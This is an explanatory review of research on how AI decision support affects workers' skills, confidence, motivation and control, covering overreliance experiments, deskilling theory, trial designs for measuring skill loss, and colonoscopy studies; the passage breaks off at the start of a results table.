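# How AI decision assistance affects people's skills, growth, enjoyment and agency at work, and how to measure it

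## AI decision support and the human outcomes beyond accuracy

AI decision support is software that suggests an answer or an action while a person makes the final decision. Radiologists, claims handlers, programmers and customer service agents all work with it. Vendors and researchers have judged it mostly by whether assisted decisions are more accurate or faster. Less research has examined whether people who use it for months or years keep their skills, go on learning, still try things unaided, enjoy the job, have a real say in it and work with their colleagues.

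The insurer Allianz's Project Nemo uses seven AI agents (programs that each carry out one part of the job) to process claims for food spoiled in a storm. One agent plans the workflow and another handles data security. Others check that the policy covers the loss, that there was a storm to match the claim, and that nothing points to fraud. Another calculates the payout, and the last writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The whole process takes under five minutes, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. The result the company reports is time saved, with food spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars now taking one day instead of several. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz* adds that the summary gives the agents' reasoning as well as their decisions, and that Allianz considers the human always responsible.

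Without Nemo, a claims handler has to open the policy, look up the weather and consider whether the claim is honest. With Nemo, the handler reads that these checks have been done. Losing much of this work may do no harm. Allianz writes that a second tool, Insurance Copilot, spares claims experts slow searches and repetitive administration, which few people would want back. But handlers also learn to judge claims by checking them.

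### A recommendation and a reason, on every case

Nemo is close to the most common design for AI decision support, in which the person sees a recommendation and an explanation for it on every case. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues call this design "simple explainable AI" in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The support stays the same regardless of how hard the case is or how experienced the user is. The explanation is meant to help the user notice when the reason for a recommendation is bad. After reviewing earlier experiments, however, Buçinca and colleagues conclude that explanations generally fail to help people judge when to rely on the AI, and that the design leads to overreliance.

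Overreliance means accepting suggestions that the person should have rejected. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Long experience offered only partial protection, as very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make mistakes in a clinic.

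Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases with access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Those who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the second group would have done better alone.

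Buçinca and colleagues attribute overreliance to shallow engagement, in which people take in the AI's suggestion and the reason for it without working through the case themselves. If that is right, shallow engagement affects learning as well as accuracy, because people learn by working through cases. An assistant that encourages people to skip the thinking would lead them into mistakes when it errs. It would also keep them from learning when it is correct, which is harder to notice.

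How often people accept AI errors, however, can depend a good deal on the form of the advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with no help or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, while a ranked list of five possible diagnoses produced no reliable gain. When the model's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still gave it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the reasoning itself, because GPT-4 was also somewhat more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which its correctness did not vary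 with the format, the step-by-step version no longer had a significant advantage.

### Handing over the work, and handing over the judgement

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator or route planning to satellite navigation, and people are mostly right to do it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that conversational AI makes it easy to go further, into "cognitive surrender", where a person accepts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Nave distinguishes the two in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Someone using a calculator offloads the arithmetic but stays in charge of the problem, while someone who surrenders lets the AI decide and then treats the decision as their own, without noticing that the AI made it.

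Shaw and Nave tested how a chatbot affects people's accuracy on seven reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others. People working alone got 45.8% right. With the chatbot available, accuracy rose to 71.0% on puzzles where it was correct and fell to 31.5% where it was wrong. When people consulted the chatbot on a puzzle where it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

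That last figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because the wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach unaided, and more than half of the answers in the group without AI were wrong. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. The results on confidence are more relevant to the longer run. Confidence was 77% among people with access to the chatbot and 65% among those without, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and it did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers grew. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors. People with a high need for cognition, a stable liking for effortful thought measured by questionnaire, consulted the chatbot less and did better on the puzzles where it was wrong.

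AI advice seems to make people less likely to decline to answer a question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions about small visual details in films that the chosen AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Small payments for accuracy, with penalties for errors, made people consult the AI a little less but did little to increase how often they said "I don't know".

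In the experiment closest to ordinary workplace software, advice appeared on the screen unasked, and the share of questions that participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. They were answering film trivia for ten cents a question, and professionals with a reputation to protect, such as those handling insurance claims, may well be more careful. Still, saying "I don't know" often leads workers to ask a colleague or go back to the file, and they have few occasions to say it when the software shows a recommendation on every case.

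Offloading can still be a sensible choice. Shaw and Nave themselves allow that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best course. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, a synthesis of a research workshop, ask when people who seem lazy are really shifting their effort to other tasks. A handler who lets Nemo look up the weather may spend the saved time on a doubtful claim or may just receive more claims, depending on the employer as much as on the software.

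### What assistance does to the person

In 2024, Buçinca and colleagues looked beyond the quality and speed of decisions and asked how AI assistance will affect people's skills and growth, enjoyment of their tasks, collaboration, and sense of agency at work. They found almost no research on designing assistants for these outcomes, and took a first step by using reinforcement learning to fit the type of support to the person and the case.

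They base their account of why these outcomes matter on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It holds that people do better work and are better off when their work meets three psychological needs. Competence, the need to be effective and to master things, corresponds to skill and growth. It also bears on initiative, since people find out what they can do by taking on tasks they might fail at. Autonomy, the need to act by one's own choice, corresponds to agency and also to initiative. Relatedness is the need for connection with other people, much of which comes through collaboration at work. Enjoyment is not a separate need. It corresponds to intrinsic motivation, doing a task because it is interesting in itself, which according to the theory increases when work meets the three needs and declines when it does not.

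The theory raises the worry that workers who receive the answer from AI on every case have little chance to exercise competence, although Buçinca and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet studied the effect over time. People can also feel more competent than they are. Shaw and Nave's participants felt more confident with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. An assistant might therefore satisfy workers' need for competence for a long time while their skill does not improve, and a survey of how capable they feel would not detect this.

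### Two older sources of the worry

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman treated the loss of skill as a question of who controls work. His central case is Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management". In the 1880s, machinists decided for themselves how to cut a piece of metal, including the speed, the depth of cut and the shape of the tool. Taylor spent 26 years testing twelve such variables and reduced the results to a kind of slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the data. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Management gathers the workers' knowledge, keeps it, and uses it to direct each step of the job. He argued that management did this deliberately, because workers who need less training are cheaper and easier to control.

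Later writers often reduced Braverman's book to a law that capitalism makes all work simpler. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman himself thought that claim too simple. *Braverman and Class Composition* (Woodcock, Briley and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more serious criticism, that he says little about how workers resist. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici) cites a counterexample to deskilling that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, a paper mill where automation gave production workers control over more of the process and some of their managers' functions.

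In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) raised a similar worry, but did not attribute the problem to anyone's bad intent. She was concerned with chemical plants and aircraft, where a machine runs the process and a person stands by to take over. Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only when people use it and see the results. A person who only monitors gets neither kind of practice, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, skills that the next generation would not have.

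The paper also covers software that only advises. Bainbridge observed that people who follow advice get no practice in being "intelligent". The same concern applies to AI decision support, although a claims handler who decides every case has more chance to practise than an operator watching dials. Whether people use that chance is an empirical question, and Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy as a sign that experienced doctors can lose skill.

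### Four separate questions

Discussions of AI at work tend not to separate four questions: whether the output improves, whether the person improves, whether the person likes the work, and who makes the decisions. An answer to one is poor evidence about the others.

Workers' output while using an AI assistant doesn't show whether they are learning from it or just need less skill to do the job. Crowston and Bolici summarise a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant suggested useful documents during chats. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14% overall and by 34% among novice and low-skilled agents, while experienced agents gained very little. Crowston and Bolici count this as deskilling because an agent no longer needs as much skill to do well. But the same figures would appear if the novices were learning quickly from the suggestions. Testing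 the agents with the assistant switched off could show which explanation is right.

Workers in that study were also more satisfied. Satisfaction is valuable in itself, but it doesn't measure skill or control. Braverman complained that social scientists studied how workers felt about their jobs without examining how management had organised those jobs. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. The automation may have been running the plant well, but the operators evidently wanted something from the work that it did not give them. Bainbridge took their behaviour as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it.

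At Allianz, claims professionals formally make the final decision, which settles who is responsible when a payment is wrong. This formal authority doesn't show how much they influence a decision when the system has already done the checks and calculated the amount. Measuring that influence would require counting how often claims professionals overrule the system and finding out whether they have the time and information to do so.

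## What counts as losing a skill, and how to test for it

An employer who wants to know whether customer support agents have learned from an AI assistant or only come to depend on it can switch it off and test them. A poor score would have at least three possible explanations. The agents may have lost skills they once had. They may never have developed those skills, because the assistant did the work that would have taught them. Or they may have picked up the assistant's mistakes. Writers on medical AI call these deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling, a set of terms that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces to Berzin and Topol.

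Pilots are a clear example of deskilling, though from autopilots rather than AI. Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with a high level of automation (described in Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024, *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*). Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next steps and recognising failed instruments, so a test of hand-flying alone would have missed most of the loss. The closest medical example is a contested study of colonoscopy, in which experienced doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

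*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of never-skilling in which a second-year resident's AI-written clinical note was flawless, but the resident struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. This is only an anecdote, and the resident might have struggled just as much without AI. Tsim and colleagues say that nobody yet has direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees.

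Mis-skilling means learning wrong habits or beliefs from the AI's errors. A trainee whose diagnostic tool regularly gives a symptom too little weight may start to do the same. As direct evidence of mis-skilling, Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than they would have with no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. But a wrong answer given while a misleading explanation is on the screen could just be overreliance. It is mis-skilling only if the student makes the same mistake later, without the AI.

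The three also differ in how easily a teacher or manager would notice them. Tsim and colleagues consider deskilling the most visible, because people's results fall below their own earlier results. Someone who never acquired a skill has no earlier results to compare against, and someone who has learned a wrong rule feels that they have learned something. Experts can fail to gain skills as well as lose them. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that an experienced programmer is a beginner again when learning an unfamiliar code library, and so could lose one skill while failing to acquire another.

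### Why assisted work cannot show the loss

Suppose an AI tool is right in 90% of cases and a doctor accepts everything it suggests. The doctor will also be right in 90% of cases, whether they are an experienced specialist, a specialist whose skill has faded, or a trainee who never had the skill. Accuracy with the tool depends on both the person and the tool, and the more the person relies on the tool, the less their own skill affects the result.

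Fan uses separate symbols for output and skill. Y is the immediate output, such as the diagnosis made or the code written. K₀ and K₁ are what the person can do unaided before and after a period of AI use, and the change in skill is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. AI companies have published analyses of millions of conversations with their assistants, which describe the tasks people bring and the output they get. These analyses don't measure K at either time, so they cannot show a change in skill, however many conversations they cover.

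Y and K can diverge even within an hour. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 American graduates work out the order of six objects from a set of logical clues. Everyone first solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes. In the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. Finally, everyone solved puzzles without help again. Wu and colleagues used people's speed and accuracy in the middle phase to predict their performance in the last one. The predictions were too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects a minute for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so some of this difference may reflect who asks for help rather than the effect of the help.

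Educational researchers have long distinguished performance, what people manage during practice, from learning, what they can still do later. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites a study in which undergraduates wrote better feedback on each other's work with an AI assistant, but lost much of that improvement when they no longer had it. The students may have learned nothing from using the assistant, without losing any skill they already had. To tell whether they lost skill, one has to know how well they would have done had they never used it.

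### Four effects of repeated assistance

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) gives the most exact account of that comparison. It considers people who make a series of decisions, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and represents each person's history as a string of ones and zeros, where 1 is a case decided with AI and 0 is a case decided without it. The last digit is the present case. For example, Y(0…0,1) is the result on a case where someone who has always worked without AI gets its help for the first time.

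Testing for skill loss involves comparing people with four histories of AI assistance. In an invented example, doctors who have never had assistance are right on 80% of cases, those receiving it for the first time on 88%, those who have had it for a long time on 86%, and those who had it for a long time and then lost it on 74%. All four figures are for the same point in time, and each effect is the difference between two of them.

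| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Y(1…1,1) − Y(0…0,0): always assisted, compared with never assisted | 86 − 80 = +6 points |
| Immediate (δ) | Y(0…0,1) − Y(0…0,0): assisted for the first time, compared with never assisted | 88 − 80 = +8 points |
| Habituation (Δ) | Y(1…1,1) − Y(0…0,1): always assisted, compared with assisted for the first time | 86 − 88 = −2 points |
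| Skilling (λ) | Y(1…1,0) − Y(0…0,0): unaided after long assistance, compared with never assisted | 74 − 80 = −6 points |

Most trials of AI assistance are designed to estimate the global effect, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τ = δ + Δ, here 8 − 2 = 6). Estimating the two parts separately is useful because they call for different remedies. If a tool helps at first and then helps less, as in the example, doctors may have come to trust it too much, or may be ignoring it because its false alarms annoyed them. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the doctors to find out which, and perhaps showing advice only on the cases where it is most useful. Harm at first followed by improvement suggests that doctors need time to learn the tool, which they should do in training rather than on patients.

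The skilling effect can't be worked out from the other three. The other scores could have stayed at 80%, 88% and 86% while doctors who lost the tool scored 84%. The skilling effect would then be +4, meaning that the doctors had learned something from using the AI. A hospital that looked only at assisted work would get the same figures whatever the skilling effect was.

A hospital that switched the tool off and compared accuracy before and after might make a different mistake by overestimating how much skill its doctors had lost. Accuracy would fall 12 points, from 86% to 74%. But doctors whose skill was untouched would also drop six points, from 86% to 80%, because they would no longer have the tool. Only the other six points are the skilling effect.

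Few trials have tested for skill loss. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 (18.6%) assessed whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the assistance ended, although participants in all 274 used the AI more than once. The count is approximate because an AI tool searched for and screened the trials, and a single human reviewer checked the data it extracted. The reviewer corrected the tool's answer to this question in 36 cases, but it would take many more errors to change the conclusion. Half of the trials asked each participant to make 28 or fewer decisions, which gives a skill little time to fade.

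De Jong (2026) similarly objects in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most experiments last a single session, and that the few longer ones have mainly tracked how much people trust and rely on the AI. Those measures can miss skill loss, because a doctor can learn when to trust a tool and still become worse at diagnosing without it.

### What a negative skilling effect leaves open

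A negative skilling effect means that people decide less well unaided than they would have if they had never used the AI. Wang and Baiocchi write that this suggests deskilling, but it does not mean that people have got worse, because the comparison is with other people at the same moment and not with their own past.

In the example, the unassisted doctors end at 80% and the former users at 74%, so the skilling effect is −6 points, whatever level both groups started from. If both began at 80%, the users lost six points, which is deskilling in the ordinary sense. If both began at 74%, the users did not improve, while the others improved with practice. If both began at 70%, both groups improved, but the users did so more slowly. Testing both groups before anyone gets the AI shows which case applies. A hospital would respond to the first case by giving specialists regular practice, and to the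 other two by changing how it trains newcomers.

Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment included such a baseline test in its first phase. Between the first phase and the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, and those with the cheaper AI improved by 1.32. Without the baseline, the cheaper-AI group's lower final score could have been mistaken for a decline, although all groups had improved a good deal. The difference between the two gains is also weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in ten.

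A test that measures only accuracy can miss a loss of skill. In the last phase of the same experiment, the groups placed objects equally accurately, but people who previously had the cheaper AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no AI.

People may also keep their skill but do worse when the tool is suddenly taken away, because they have arranged their work around it or are tired from the session in which they used it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the timing of the test can matter. In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, first alone, then after discussing the same items with a chatbot, and then alone again on new items. Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Unaided accuracy on the new items was 15.3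 points lower in the last session than in the first. But accuracy at the start of the session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the same period, which was not statistically significant.

Rani and colleagues conclude that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the larger fall. The smaller fall does not prove that people kept their skill, since its margin of error runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 15.3. The study also had no group that did the task for four weeks without AI, so nobody knows whether accuracy would have fallen anyway as people grew bored. Without that comparison, the study cannot be used to calculate a skilling effect.

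A second unaided test, some days or weeks after the first, helps to separate temporary disruption from loss of skill. Former users who catch up within a few cases probably still had the skill, while those who need months of practice probably did not. A delayed test also shows whether gains last. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and tested them unaided immediately afterwards and again a week later. Access to AI raised scores on the first test, and a smaller gain remained on the second. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who used it as a tutor may have been more motivated to begin with.

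People may also do worse because they try less. Someone used to getting an answer in seconds may give up on a hard case they could have solved, and Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which AI help made people less persistent. To check for this, researchers can record how long people spend on each unaided case and how many they skip. They can also pay people for correct answers. If the performance gap shrinks when the pay is high, lower effort caused part of it.

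Effort during the assisted period may explain why skill failed to develop. Wu and colleagues measured effort by solo share, the fraction of the time on a puzzle that a person spent before first asking the AI. People with a higher solo share gained more skill, while the number of times they asked made no difference after adjusting for effort and starting ability. Solo share is a rough measure, because a minute spent staring at the screen before asking counts the same as a minute spent thinking.

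Finally, researchers need to establish exactly what people can no longer do. Fan counts the ability to handle new kinds of problem as part of unaided capability, and researchers test it with transfer tasks. If former users match the control group on familiar cases but fail on unfamiliar ones, they have kept a routine without the understanding behind it. If they struggle only with the old software's screens, the underlying skill is probably intact.

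Mis-skilling needs its own test, because average accuracy can hide it. A doctor may get better at most diagnoses and still pick up one of the tool's errors. The unaided test should therefore include the kinds of cases the AI got wrong, and researchers should count how often people make the same mistake as the AI. A control group is necessary here too, because people make some of the AI's errors on their own, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

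### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects in one trial. People are randomly assigned to have the AI throughout, never have it, start without it and receive it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. Hospitals already run "stepped wedge" trials, in which clinics adopt a new treatment one after another. The double wedge adds staggered withdrawals, because otherwise nobody would work unaided after a period of assistance.

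In a trial with five time points, researchers can compare four groups at the fourth point. People who have not yet had the AI, including those due to start at the fifth point, provide the never-assisted figure. Those who start at the fourth provide the first-assistance figure. Those who have had the AI all along, including those due to lose it at the fifth, provide the long-assistance figure. Those who lose it at the fourth provide the withdrawal figure. Because assignment to schedules was random, the groups should otherwise be alike.

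This calculation measures the skilling effect at the first decision after the AI is removed, when any disruption would be worst. People who lose the AI stay without it until the trial ends, so their later decisions can serve as a delayed retest.

The design needs a lot of people because it requires twice as many schedules as time points. The typical trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 participants, each making 28 decisions. If every decision were a time point, there would be 56 schedules with fewer than two people on each. Switching people by week instead of by case would presumably make this manageable, but the picture would be less detailed. A researcher who wants to measure only the skilling effect needs just two groups, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. One group works with AI and the other without, and then everyone works unaided.

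An alternative that yields many comparisons from few doctors is to randomise case by case, so that each doctor gets the AI for some patients and not for others. In the review, 52 of the 274 trials did this. The design assumes that having the AI on one case does not affect how the doctor decides the next. If it does, the unassisted cases no longer show how doctors perform without AI, because the same doctors used it recently, and the assisted cases don't show the result of using it all the time.

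The invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the AI is on for a random half of the cases, and half the exposure produces half of the long-run change. Accuracy would then settle at 87% on assisted cases, midway between 88% and 86%, and at 77% on unassisted cases, midway between 80% and 74%. The trial would show a benefit of ten points when the true global effect is six. Most of the error arises because the doctors' lost skill lowers accuracy on the unassisted cases, which makes the AI look better.

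Wang and Baiocchi show that case-by-case trials can misestimate the AI's benefit even when no one loses skill. They modelled doctors who increasingly agree with the AI, doctors who come to ignore it, and doctors who gradually learn when it is right. In all three models, a long trial with AI on half of the cases captures only half of the habituation effect. It therefore understates the AI's benefit when habituation improves decisions and overstates it when habituation worsens them.

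The biased case-by-case method can still be the better choice for a small trial, because its estimates vary less. In simulations of doctors who grow more inclined to agree with the AI, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately only with more than about 175 participants when past exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. But a case-by-case trial of any size offers no straightforward way to estimate the skilling effect.

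The framework covers discrete decisions, such as whether to admit a patient, on which the AI recommends one action. The AI must also stay the same throughout the trial. If its vendor updated it halfway through, people on different schedules would have got used to different tools. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that the framework doesn't cover a chatbot whose answers depend on how the user phrases the question and which adapts to that user over time, although they think the same concepts apply. The calculations also assume that participants don't influence one another. Doctors on the same ward do, for instance by telling colleagues that the tool is unreliable, so a trial may have to assign schedules to whole hospitals instead of individual doctors.

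### Why asking people is not enough

Macnamara and colleagues argue that people may not notice when their skills have declined, so asking them, though far easier than testing them, may give the wrong answer. A surgeon who has not operated for a year knows that they are out of practice, but one who operates every day with an AI assistant has stopped practising only part of the job, such as choosing the technique or navigating difficult anatomy. The operations keep going well, so nothing prompts the surgeon to wonder how they would go without help. Learners are even less able to judge, because they have never done the task well alone. This argument is theoretical, and Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

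Later experiments support part of it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores on law-school admission questions by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared several kinds of assistant in a study of 85 people. Those who used a standard assistant felt they understood the material well, but they learned the least. Both studies concern how people judged work or learning they had just done with AI, which is not quite the same as failing to notice a decline over months.

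Rani and colleagues came closer to that by asking participants in the first and last sessions whether the chatbot had taught them to spot false news. Eighteen of the 67 doubted it at first but later said that it had, although the group's unaided accuracy did not improve over the month. The researchers sorted these answers loosely, however. They used the same participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

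*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a firmer comparison. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse in a later exam than students who had practised without it, and did not realise it. How much people misjudge their own understanding also seems to depend on the assistant. In the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, people judged their understanding most accurately when they used a version that demanded more mental effort. Researchers cannot measure how much respondents misjudge their understanding from a survey alone.

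Surveys of professionals share this weakness and have others. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld surveyed 403 professional writers for *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026). Writers who saw AI mainly as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but Varanasi and colleagues also associate this attitude with long-term skill deterioration. They surveyed each writer only once, and asked what the writers did to maintain their skills instead of testing how well they wrote. They chose this measure partly because professionals may be unaware of their own decline. That is sensible for a survey, but a writer can practise less without getting worse.

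People misjudge even how much they use AI. In the experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use it on 33% of simple tasks but used it on 47%. A study that compares self-described heavy and light users may therefore put many of them in the wrong group. Software logs measure use more reliably, and a test taken without AI is a better measure of skill. Self-reports become informative when researchers collect them alongside such a test, for example by asking people to predict their scores beforehand. The predictions can show whether workers who have lost skill know it, which matters because those who don't know have no reason to ask for practice or a second opinion.

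## Whether experienced workers lose skills they already had

Employers rarely switch off a tool that seems to help, so few researchers have been able to test experienced workers without AI after a period of using it. Colonoscopy is an exception, because clinics in AI trials use the tool for some patients and not for others.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The AI marks anything on the screen that resembles one. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

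### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was on. The study excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to allow for doctors getting used to it. The comparison covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

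The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be much smaller than six points.

A change in the patients could also explain the fall in the detection rate, because the researchers could not randomise people between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The centres did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall was about as large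 after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, they could not adjust for every difference between the patients, and they did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

The procedures done with AI raise the same doubt. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Yet an earlier randomised trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors' own contribution had dropped by more than the AI added, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them perform worse without AI than they used to. Wang and Baiocchi describe this bias in trials that switch AI on and off from case to case.

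Another objection, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* repeats, is that the study's secondary outcomes should have fallen significantly if the doctors had lost skill, but didn't. The number of adenomas found per procedure did fall by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The detection rate fell by the same proportion. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. Advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a doctor paying slightly less attention would probably miss small ones first. If so, the consequences for patients may be milder than the six-point fall in the detection rate suggests.

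The fall was also very uneven. It was 12.1 points at the centre with the highest initial detection rate (39.7%) and less than one point at the centre with the lowest (21.7%). The five female doctors' combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped by only 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may be partly responsible, since unusually high rates tend to come down on their own. That would help explain which centres' rates fell most, but it would explain the fall in the average only if all four centres happened to start from an unusually good few months.

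If the fall was real, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They had decades of experience and still did almost half of their procedures without AI in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to test this idea. Shorter withdrawal times would suggest less effort, while unchanged times would suggest that doctors looked for as long as before but saw less.

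Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, propose that doctors may have shifted their attention to other tasks instead of losing skill. While the AI detects polyps, an endoscopist might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or on telling dangerous growths from harmless ones. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish records contain no measure of those other tasks, so the proposal is untested. Even if it is correct, it would not remove the risk to patients examined without the AI.

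In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said that the study was designed to generate hypotheses, and that researchers now need to run high-quality trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Trials and studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Mori also co-authored the Polish study. Each doctor performed colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then after the researchers had taken it away. The researchers aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies per doctor in each phase, and the doctors performed 5,013 in total. Six doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the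 doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that the Norwegian quality registry uses because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
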